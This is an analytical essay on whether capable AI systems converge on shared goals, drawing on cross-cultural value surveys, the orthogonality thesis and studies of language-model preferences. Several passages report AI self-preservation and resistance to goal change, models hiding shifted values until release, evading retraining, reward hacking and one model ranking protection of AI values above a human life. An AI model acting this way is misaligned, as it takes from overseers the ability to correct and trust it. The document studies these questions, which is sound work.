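
All the societies in these studies are human. People in both Finland and China feel hunger and pain, depend on adults for years as children, and need company. Schwartz and Bardi attribute the common ranking partly to human nature. For example, they link the value people place on pleasure and excitement to the body's needs, and suggest that people find close relationships and independence satisfying in themselves.

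If the likeness comes from shared biology, it is very weak evidence about minds built differently. Adding more countries would not help, because their people would be human too, so for this purpose the 76 countries are closer to one observation than to 76 independent ones. An agent with no body, childhood or relatives would lack several of the most likely causes of human agreement, however intelligent it was.

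One reply is that some shared values may come from problems that any cooperating agents face. Schwartz and Bardi think a society has to keep relations among its members cooperative, get people to do productive work, and satisfy some of their personal desires. Cooperation and work don't require a human body, though the desires depend on what kind of creature has them. Agents of any kind that rely on one another have reason to favour honesty and resist those who seek to dominate.

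The exceptions to the common ranking give this reply some support. People in the Black African samples and students in Fiji ranked conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African samples differed because their households averaged more than ten people, often from several generations, and would have been hard to run without strict rules. If that is right, people with the same biology ranked values differently because they faced a different problem of cooperation. The explanation is tentative, though, and the data from several of these samples were unreliable.

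Even if the reply is right, agents can solve a problem of cooperation without sharing final goals. Suppose one agent wants paperclips and another wants stamps. Each gains 3 units of what it wants in every round in which both keep an agreement, and 1 in every round without cooperation. An agent that cheats gains 5 once, and then neither trusts the other again. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the agreement pays when

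δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Both agents would then behave honestly as long as another round was likely enough, without caring what the other wanted. If one of them became able to gain 2.9 per round on its own, it would stay honest only if δ were at least about 0.95. Shared problems therefore produce shared rules most reliably among agents that need each other.

People often come to value honesty for its own sake. Schwartz and Bardi note that groups have a reason to encourage this, since members who have internalized a value need less supervision. This may be the best argument that cooperating agents of any kind come to share final goals. But it applies only to agents whose goals the group can shape, as human groups shape children's goals.

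### Whether agreement about means would last

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of today's moral agreement is about means and would break down as people gained more power to get exactly what they want. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for so many ends that people with very different final goals all support them. One person may think that only pleasure makes a life good and another that getting what one wants matters, but both would like to see disease cured and extreme poverty ended.

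Their agreement lasts only while such improvements are still available. With enough technology, the first might want to create uniformly blissful beings with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each side listing its priorities in order. The lists may match for many items, but eventually one side's next priority rules out what the other wants most. Even two people who wanted the most pleasure possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain should have them.

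A related hope is that abundance would make people more alike by satisfying their private wants and leaving them to spend the rest on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a rough test using billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. A 5 percent return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 percent of the return. This figure may understate their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income, and gifts may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend. But great wealth has not led them all to the same goal.

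MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point by comparing moral reflection to walkers who set out from one spot, but how far apart the walkers get depends on how they walk. Walking a hundred miles takes each of them about 16,000 times as far as walking ten metres. If they walk in straight lines, the distance between them also becomes about 16,000 times as large. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's mathematical version, each walker instead wanders at random, independently of the others. The expected distance between them then grows with the square root of time, so it would be only about 127 times as large after a hundred miles of walking as after ten metres.

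The best objection is that people who reflect hear the same arguments, learn the same facts and notice many of the same mistakes, so their values don't wander independently. Even a weak pull towards common conclusions can keep them much closer together over a long walk. Suppose each walker moves along a line in random steps of typical size 1. After 10,000 steps, two walkers will typically be about 141 apart. If each also drifts towards a shared destination by 1 percent of the remaining distance at every step, they will typically be only about 10 apart.

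The objection works only if the walkers are drawn to the same place. If two walkers drift at the same rate towards different places that are 200 apart, they end up about 200 apart, further than if nothing had pulled them. Human nature could draw humans towards the same values, but it would give other kinds of mind no reason to adopt them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that its pull is strong enough even for humans. They think different kinds of beings would agree only if something in the world itself attracted them to the same values, such as much stronger arguments for the correct moral view, or experiences whose value is obvious to whoever has them.

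MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about human convergence depend partly on how much agreement they require. They think the best futures are a very narrow target, so people who agreed on nearly everything could still lose most of what each cares about. The convergence claim requires only that goals move closer together as capability rises. A modest tendency in that direction could satisfy the claim and still leave people far short of the agreement MacAskill and Moorhouse require.

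## What each pattern would imply for AI goals

Premise 5 is that whatever changed societies' values would also act on AI systems. To judge it, we have to ask what in an AI system corresponds to a society's wealth, heritage and contact with other societies. Some of these matches are fairly close, but the match between wealth and capability, which matters most for the convergence claim, is poor.

### Matching societies to AI systems

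Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers change how it behaves, for example by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding answers that people prefer.

| In a society | Nearest match in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Growing wealth and technology | Growing capability | Wealth makes childhood safer and changes people's work, but a model has no childhood and earns no wages |
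| Cultural heritage | Training data and training objectives | Nobody chose a society's heritage, but developers choose much of a model's |
| Young people replacing the old | New models replacing old ones | Developers decide what a new model learns, whatever the old one valued |
| Contact with other societies | Shared data, and models that learn from other models' answers | A model can copy another closely without admiring it, trading with it or fearing it |

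Inglehart argues that wealth changes values because it lets children grow up secure. A model becomes more capable mainly through more or better training, and that training can change its goals directly. If more capable models shared goals, this might be because their developers had trained them towards the same goals while making them more capable.

Heritage and training data match better. Bostrom lists inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligence will want. His example is a computer copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's motives. A language model is much less like a person than such a copy, but it picks up human attitudes from human text. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That now looks doubtful for systems that start from human text, although a model can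 reproduce human attitudes without having them as final goals.

A society is also made up of many agents, unlike an AI system. Its average values can change as younger generations replace older ones, even if nobody changes their mind. An AI system's goals change only if it or someone else changes them. A series of models is more like a series of generations, since each new model can start with different goals. But human generations overlap for decades and each raises the next, while a company can replace a model for all its users in a day.

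### Agents that protect their goals

The main reason to expect a capable AI system to behave differently from a society is Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity, that an agent has reason to keep its final goals unchanged. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips that would result, so it would usually refuse to switch.

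Häggström also describes a case in which the paperclip AI would change its goal. A more powerful AI that can read its code offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip AI rewrites its own goal. The Mormon Church's retreat from polygamy under government pressure was a little like this. Contact between AI systems could therefore bring their final goals together, but the shared goals would be those of the most powerful system.

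Häggström agrees with Bostrom that people often don't know what their final goals are, and adds that this makes us easy to influence. If he is right, human values change partly because people are confused about their goals, and a more capable agent might not share that confusion.

But AI systems don't necessarily protect their goals, and how strongly they do seems to depend on their training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which versions of five models were trained to identify with different things, such as their goals, their preferences or their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The training text described no preferences, intentions or actions. Compared with the original models, those trained to identify with their goals were 8 percentage points more likely to reject a change that would end those goals. The increase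 was 24 points for preferences and 45 for weights. Capability alone can't explain these differences, because they appeared between versions of the same model.

Developers can also retrain a model whether or not the change serves its current goals. Even a government that writes every textbook doesn't have that much control over its citizens' values. Retraining could make AI systems' goals more or less alike, depending on whether their developers want similar things. A very capable system might learn to prevent or evade retraining. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that a system whose values had shifted during training would have a reason to hide this until its developers released it.

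### If societies' values had converged

Even if societies' values had clearly converged, this would support the convergence claim about AI only if the same causes affected AI systems. Better reasoning is the cause most likely to apply to AI, but the evidence that it directly changed human values is weak. Security would apply only if an AI had something like a need for safety that could be met early in its development.

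The other causes could make AI systems alike even if capability contributed little. Two companies that train their models on similar text give them a similar heritage. If their customers want polite and helpful assistants, both companies have a reason to train for that. Customers will also abandon models they dislike.

Heylighen argues that evolved intelligence has values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Something similar may be true of AI systems, since what they learn depends on what their training rewards. If so, different rewards would produce different values, and the link between intelligence and values would give no reason to expect capable systems to share values.

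Häggström, who credits Armstrong with the idea, pictures an agent's final goal as something that may move along a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths end. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers the true morality and acts on it, all paths end in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of end points, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which paths lead there. The earlier example of young people who each copy the majority of three elders has two basins, one on either side of 50 percent support.

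Human societies could converge even if there are many basins of attraction, because they might all have started in the same one. An AI system with a very different starting point could become just as capable and end up with different goals.

### If differences last

If equally developed societies kept different values, that would suggest that starting values can persist as capability grows. Applied to AI, this means that a system with a badly chosen goal would not correct it merely by becoming more capable. Two systems could both improve enormously and still have goals as different as they were at first.

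Capability could still affect goals even if differences lasted. In the surveys, most societies moved towards individual freedom but stayed apart or moved further apart. If AI systems' goals also shifted in a common direction as the systems became more capable, but stayed apart, a system's capability would help predict its goals. Both the independence reading of orthogonality and the convergence claim would then be false.

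Lasting differences among human societies give some reason to doubt the convergence claim. People everywhere have the same kind of brain, and their societies trade with one another and share the same science. If their values still stay apart, minds with less in common have less reason to converge. But much of what keeps societies apart may be separate schools, laws and customs. In the research on the plough, at least half of the apparent effect of ancestry was absent among people whose parents had moved to another country. AI models that learn from similar text may differ less in upbringing than people in Sweden and Pakistan do, so their goals could be close from the beginning. They would then agree because they started close together, whatever the later effect of capability.

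### If history matters

Path dependence would suggest that early training has lasting effects on a model's goals. Researchers can test this more directly in AI than in societies, because they can repeat a model's training with one thing changed.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of the same size, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic text, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The synthetic text described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's text and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor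 can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Added examples of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Added examples of AI behaving well | 9% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9 percent of the time versus 34 percent). Adding examples of good behaviour lowered average scores on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Models of nearly the same capability can therefore differ widely in which actions they choose, at least on a multiple-choice test, though these choices may not reflect final goals.

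Two results count against the idea that early training decides everything. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because the bad behaviour had become easier to find and remove in later training. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit.

Later stages of training also seem to have lasting effects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They found that the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, mostly set its opinions. Training one model on real chatbot conversations quickly raised its share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points, while training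 the same model on artificial tasks instead raised its share of supportive responses by 15 points.

Training on people's preferences between answers came next and usually changed opinions less. Most shifts on three topics were 13 points or smaller, although one reached 27. Bhatia and colleagues say this is because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When they used answers with clearly different values, this stage could change the model's opinions too. So the earlier opinions had lasted partly because the later training didn't push strongly against them. We would infer stronger path dependence if a model kept its values despite strong pressure to change.

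A better test would give two copies of a model the same training in opposite orders. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment of this kind. One copy would first learn rules of conduct from human feedback and then practise tasks that reward only success, while the other would do the tasks first. If the two copies then behaved differently, the order must have mattered. Research cited in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it does. In that research, models exposed to material early were more resistant to later training, and earlier safety training produced more robust models.

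None of these experiments shows that capability enlarges differences, as wealth might among societies. To test that, researchers could train a small and a large model on each of two contrasting sets of text, then check whether the two large models differed more in their goals than the two small ones. If they did, c would be positive in the earlier model of heritage and wealth.

Capability could also make AI systems behave more differently from one another without changing their goals, much as Talhelm thinks wealth lets people act on preferences that poverty had suppressed.

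The differences might also last much longer than those between human societies. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists developments that could make early choices very persistent, including AI-enforced institutions, beings that never die, and lasting self-modification. Human values could change partly because no generation stays in charge forever. An AI system that could copy itself and guard its goals would not have to give way to a new generation, so path dependence could be stronger for AI than anything in the surveys.

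### How much the surveys should change our estimate

None of the three patterns bears on the possibility reading of orthogonality, which Armstrong defends as a claim about which agents could exist. Even persistent differences between societies would not prove it, because human goals cover only a small part of the range of possible goals.

The patterns can only change how likely we think various AI goals are. Even a strong tendency towards shared goals would not guarantee them, but it would still matter a great deal to someone estimating the risk.

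An invented example shows how large the change in probability might be. Suppose we begin with a probability of 0.5 that capability tends to unite human societies' final goals. The surveys then show societies moving in a common direction while the gaps between them widen and level off. We judge that this pattern had a 0.2 chance of appearing if capability does unite goals, since some societies may only be late, and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

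(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

This is an estimate about societies. Suppose there is only a 0.2 chance that the answer for AI is the same as the answer for societies because the same causes are at work, and that otherwise the surveys tell us nothing about AI. If our starting estimate for AI was also 0.5, it becomes

0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46

The next table changes one input at a time, apart from the starting probability, which is always the same for societies and AI.

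| Change to the example | New estimate for societies | New estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Pattern fairly likely even if capability unites goals (0.35) | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Pattern very unlikely if capability unites goals (0.05) | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Societies more informative about AI (0.5) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Societies fully informative about AI (1) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Higher starting probability (0.8) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
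| Lower starting probability (0.2) | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The weight we give to societies limits how much any survey could tell us about AI. With a weight of 0.2, even conclusive proof that capability doesn't unite human goals would lower the AI estimate only from 0.5 to 0.4. If the surveys had shown some other pattern, such as clear convergence, the chances in the example would be 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, and the AI estimate would have risen only to 0.52. Anyone who takes encouragement from moral progress or warning from the surveys therefore needs to explain why societies are a good guide to AI.

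The weight of 0.2 is a guess. A higher weight would be reasonable for someone who thinks reasoning caused most of the change in human values, and a lower one for someone who thinks security and new kinds of work did.

### Whether intelligent agents would rethink their goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reach a view about AI goals without relying on evidence about societies. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They consider the orthogonality thesis plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. But they think that to escape human control, a machine would need *general* intelligence like people's, which includes the ability to reflect on goals.

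Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can do this would not also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can reconsider their goals in this way. An adult playing chess with a child may decide to lose, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless.

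If reflection led all capable agents to the same conclusions, the convergence claim would follow whatever the surveys showed. Müller and Cannon don't claim that it would. They also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, so machines that reflected well might reach conclusions we wouldn't welcome.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could understand moral claims without adopting them. If "bad" means something like "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent agent should be better at rejecting the false claim that it is. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the superintelligence can agree that killing everyone is bad and not care. It would change course only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them made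 the agent act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as maximising paperclips are possible.

Dung similarly distinguishes ability from motive. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still not want to follow the advice in them. He then considers moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without having some motive or reason to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65 percent accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths.

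Dung argues that internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement, although it seems to imply that a machine that knew the moral truth would act on it. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed without hesitation, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be no less dangerous. If internalism is true, an agent might even have a reason to avoid moral enquiry. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if moral beliefs motivate people, some will prefer not to learn truths that would turn them against their own interests. An AI that wanted to protect its goals would have the same reason.

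The strongest evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that humans seem to revise their final goals. Dung first answers that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is unconvincing because it would mean that nobody wants justice or a friend's happiness for its own sake. His better answer is that developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. Some game-playing systems learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. They became very good at getting the reward without developing any tendency to evaluate whether it was worth getting.

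Those systems had narrow abilities, though, and reward doesn't always determine what a system pursues. Dale and Saad describe *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system pursues the right goal in training but competently pursues a wrong one afterwards. This counts against any simple rule that a system's goal is its reward, but it gives no reason to expect capable systems to settle on the same goals.

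Reflection could also change an AI system's goals without making them more like ours. Dale and Saad consider arguments that we should doubt some of our values because natural selection produced them without regard to whether they were correct. An AI system might find these arguments convincing and drop values its developers wanted it to keep. For example, a system trained to reject bias in favour of one's own species might go on to reject special concern for friends and family. Other systems might reject the same arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that thinkers can differ in how they reflect as well as in where they start, for instance in how much weight they give to intuitions compared with simple principles. The goals a system reached through reflection would then also depend on its starting point and how it reflected.

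A more modest argument is that the training that makes a system intelligent usually gives it good values as well. Dung discusses a version from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to its other features. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) grants that smarter systems do better on average at planning far ahead and handling the people their actions affect, but argues that wisdom is still separable from intelligence because a system can pursue a goal very well without asking whether it is worth pursuing. This supports the possibility reading more than the independence reading, since separable things can still usually occur together. But handling people well may be only a skill, which con artists also have, rather than a sign of good values.

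Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with the broad abilities of a superintelligence using almost any reward, as they can with a game-playing system. If only certain rewards produce such abilities, capability would indirectly limit which goals a system could have. That would support the convergence claim more directly than any trend in human values, but only if the limits were tight enough to make different systems' final goals more similar.

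## Whether more capable AI models share preferences

Researchers can test the convergence claim more directly on AI models than on societies, because they can give the same choices to many models of known ability. Several teams have done so since 2025 and found that current models often prefer the same things. One team also found that the similarity increases with capability. It is harder to establish that capability causes the similarity, or that the measured preferences are goals.

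### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 18 open-source and five proprietary language models, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

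They then looked for the utilities, numbers representing how much a model prefers each outcome, that best reproduced its choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ belong to x, μ₂ and σ₂ belong to y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the preferred outcome about 92 percent of the time. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs whose order was still in doubt.

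The researchers compared each pair of models by calculating the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 when the two sets of utilities are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. They ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. As scores rose, the models' utilities became substantially more similar, and the spread of utilities among models with similar scores fell. This narrowing is the AI counterpart of a fall in the spread of countries' average values, and it is the most direct support for the convergence claim.

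Some of the rise may come from better comprehension. A model has to understand what an asteroid impact would do before it can consistently rank one below a kayak. Other items on the list, such as receiving $10 or $500,000, are useful for almost any final goal, so models with quite different goals should rank them the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models increasingly valued intermediate states for the outcomes they were likely to lead to. Models that agree on such items could therefore be valuing them as means to different final goals.

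Comprehension is a weaker explanation for the researchers' findings on politics, since real politicians understand policies and still disagree about them. The researchers asked models to choose between 150 proposed US policies, then compared the models' utilities with those of simulated politicians. The models clustered closely, while the simulated politicians were divided between left and right. But this shows only that the models were alike, which could have been for reasons unrelated to capability.

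### Ten models and 47 people

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models on everyday dilemmas. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people described problems with work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible responses to each post, and each response expressed one of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, such as security or benevolence. The researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions.

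They tested five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5). For each model, they calculated how often it chose each of the ten values. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.99 to 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between individuals ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

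That contrast exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each person answered about 107 questions. If someone's true rate of choosing a value is 10 percent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 2.9 percentage points over 107 answers, but by only 0.24 points over 15,000. The 47 people also form 1,081 pairs, and if everyone's ten scores were independent random numbers, we would expect three or four pairs to have a correlation below −0.79. The lowest human correlation is therefore weak evidence of real disagreement, though people surely do differ.

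A correlation between ten overall rates is also weak evidence that models make the same individual decisions. Two models could have the same overall rate for security, each choosing it in 10 percent of cases, but never choose it in the same dilemma.

The average person's choices correlated with the average model's at 0.99, so models may resemble one another because each gives roughly the advice the average person would give. Alternatively, the responses written for some values may have been better advice, in which case sensible people and models would choose them whatever their own values.

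Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about their values. The answers only weakly predicted choices in the dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The models agreed less on the questionnaire than in the dilemmas. Gemini's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, while every pair that didn't include Gemini had a correlation above 0.85.

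Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same ethical labels about 91 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human label in 88 to 89 percent of cases. But the paper also compares the reasons behind the labels, and warns that models and people can reach the same judgement on different moral grounds.

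### Choosing tasks and then doing them

A model that only names the outcome it prefers faces no consequence for its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from the website Quora. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of work assignments.

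Models generally preferred explaining concepts over recommending products or making ethical judgements. They preferred scientific and technical work over real estate work. The table gives the median correlation between pairs of models.

| What the models ranked | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 types of question | 0.79 |
| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| 9 sectors of work | 0.53 |
| 180 individual work tasks | 0.46 |

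The lower figures for individual questions and tasks partly reflect noise, because each question was compared with only nine others and each task with only eight. Noise may also explain some of the weaker agreement about work. Several models strongly favoured whichever task came first, Llama 3.3 70B by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the choices of a model that nearly always picks the first option reveal little about its preferences. Even so, some pairs of models showed no agreement about work, and a few had slightly opposed preferences.

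On work tasks, stronger models tended to agree more with other stronger models, and weaker models with other weaker ones. These two clusters suggest that preferences change with capability, which counts against the independence reading of orthogonality. They don't support the convergence claim, because if capability brought preferences together, strong models should agree with one another more than weak ones do. Another result also suggests that preferences change with capability, without showing that they converge. More capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative.

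The researchers also gave the models free time. All 20 wrote similar essays when invited to write about anything they liked. A model labelled 84 percent of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models diverged once they had a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped early.

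Talhelm expects wealth to bring out differences between societies in much the same way. More capable models also covered more topics in a session. But no one used the same measure of similarity for the essays and the tool sessions, and a model's interest in astronomy news may be no more of a preference than its answer of "oak" when someone asks it to name a tree.

Models stronger than any in these experiments now exist. In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, by making them choose between pairs of people, companies or countries. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) describes the models as ranking the world nearly identically. All the models named on the dashboard are highly capable, so it offers little evidence on whether weaker models agree less.

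### Why coherence is different from agreement

An agent's preferences are coherent if they fit together. A model that always prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Another model might rank the three options in the opposite order just as reliably, and its preferences would be equally coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles). When the researchers excluded models with a strong habit of choosing by position, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

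More coherent answers can make models look more alike even if their underlying preferences haven't moved. Random error lowers the correlation between any two sets of measurements, roughly according to

measured agreement = true agreement × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' utilities, meaning the share of their variation that isn't noise. Suppose the true agreement between any two models is always 0.9. If two weak models have reliabilities of 0.4, researchers will measure an agreement of 0.36. For two strong models with reliabilities of 0.95, they will measure about 0.86. A plot of agreement against capability would then show dramatic convergence where there was none.

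We don't know how much of the rise that Mazeika and colleagues reported comes from this. They could check by splitting each model's answers in half, fitting utilities to each half, and using the agreement between the halves to correct for noise. If the rise remained after the correction, it would be much better evidence.

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that a weak model may have no stable preferences, in which case its noise hides no underlying agreement. Models would then first acquire preferences as they became more capable, and those preferences would be similar. This would differ from what the convergence claim predicts for agents that already have conflicting final goals.

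Newer work also questions how coherent the strong models are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same unrelated outcome, making 30 comparisons for each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, if it prefers a 10 percent fall in poverty to some other benefit, it should be at least as ready to choose a 20 percent fall.

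On average, only 59.5 percent of these sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent, when it could reason before answering. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size mattered less than reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one tiny dip makes a whole sequence fail, and most choices did move in the right direction. But it is also lenient, because a model that always chose the same option, however good the alternative became, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's average choices barely changed across the seven versions, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the changes. Ajayi and colleagues have shown that preferences that look orderly on a fixed list can become inconsistent when the outcomes change slightly, but their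 results don't settle whether coherence grows with capability.

### Preferences that depend on the setting

If a model's preferences are final goals, they should stay much the same whether it is writing a news article or a school essay. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with two Llama models, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the models choices between 50 outcomes in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script.

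The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61 percent of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across the five settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It never did so in a plain question, a news article or a Reddit post.

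Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting, and the smallest Llama model was the least. The comparison covers only five models, so it is weak evidence that sensitivity grows with capability. If it does, two strong models could agree closely on plain questions, the source of most evidence for agreement, but less closely in their actual work.

*GYROval* (2026) varied the kind of decision instead. It measured how often models chose emancipative or secular options when giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, or judging another person's behaviour. Across the models, the average share was 57 percent when acting as agents and 80 percent when judging others. Two leading models also differed considerably, with Claude Sonnet's share 16 to 30 percentage points higher than GPT-5's for every kind of decision. Human societies have moved furthest apart on these values,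 and strong models evidently don't give identical answers on them either.

Models can also handle a conflict of values in different ways. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro fully complied in all 100 responses to requests that put values in conflict, and GPT-5 did so in 93. Claude Opus 4.7 complied in 35 and asked a clarifying question in 60. Asking for clarification may reflect a policy about when to answer more than a difference in preferences, but people relying on the models still see different behaviour.

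### Whether preferred outcomes motivate models

People usually try harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, do too. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

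Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was done for. They preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

Telling the models that the competition was important and that they had to perform well improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better work without that prompting. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. The models' own rankings, however, made no detectable difference.

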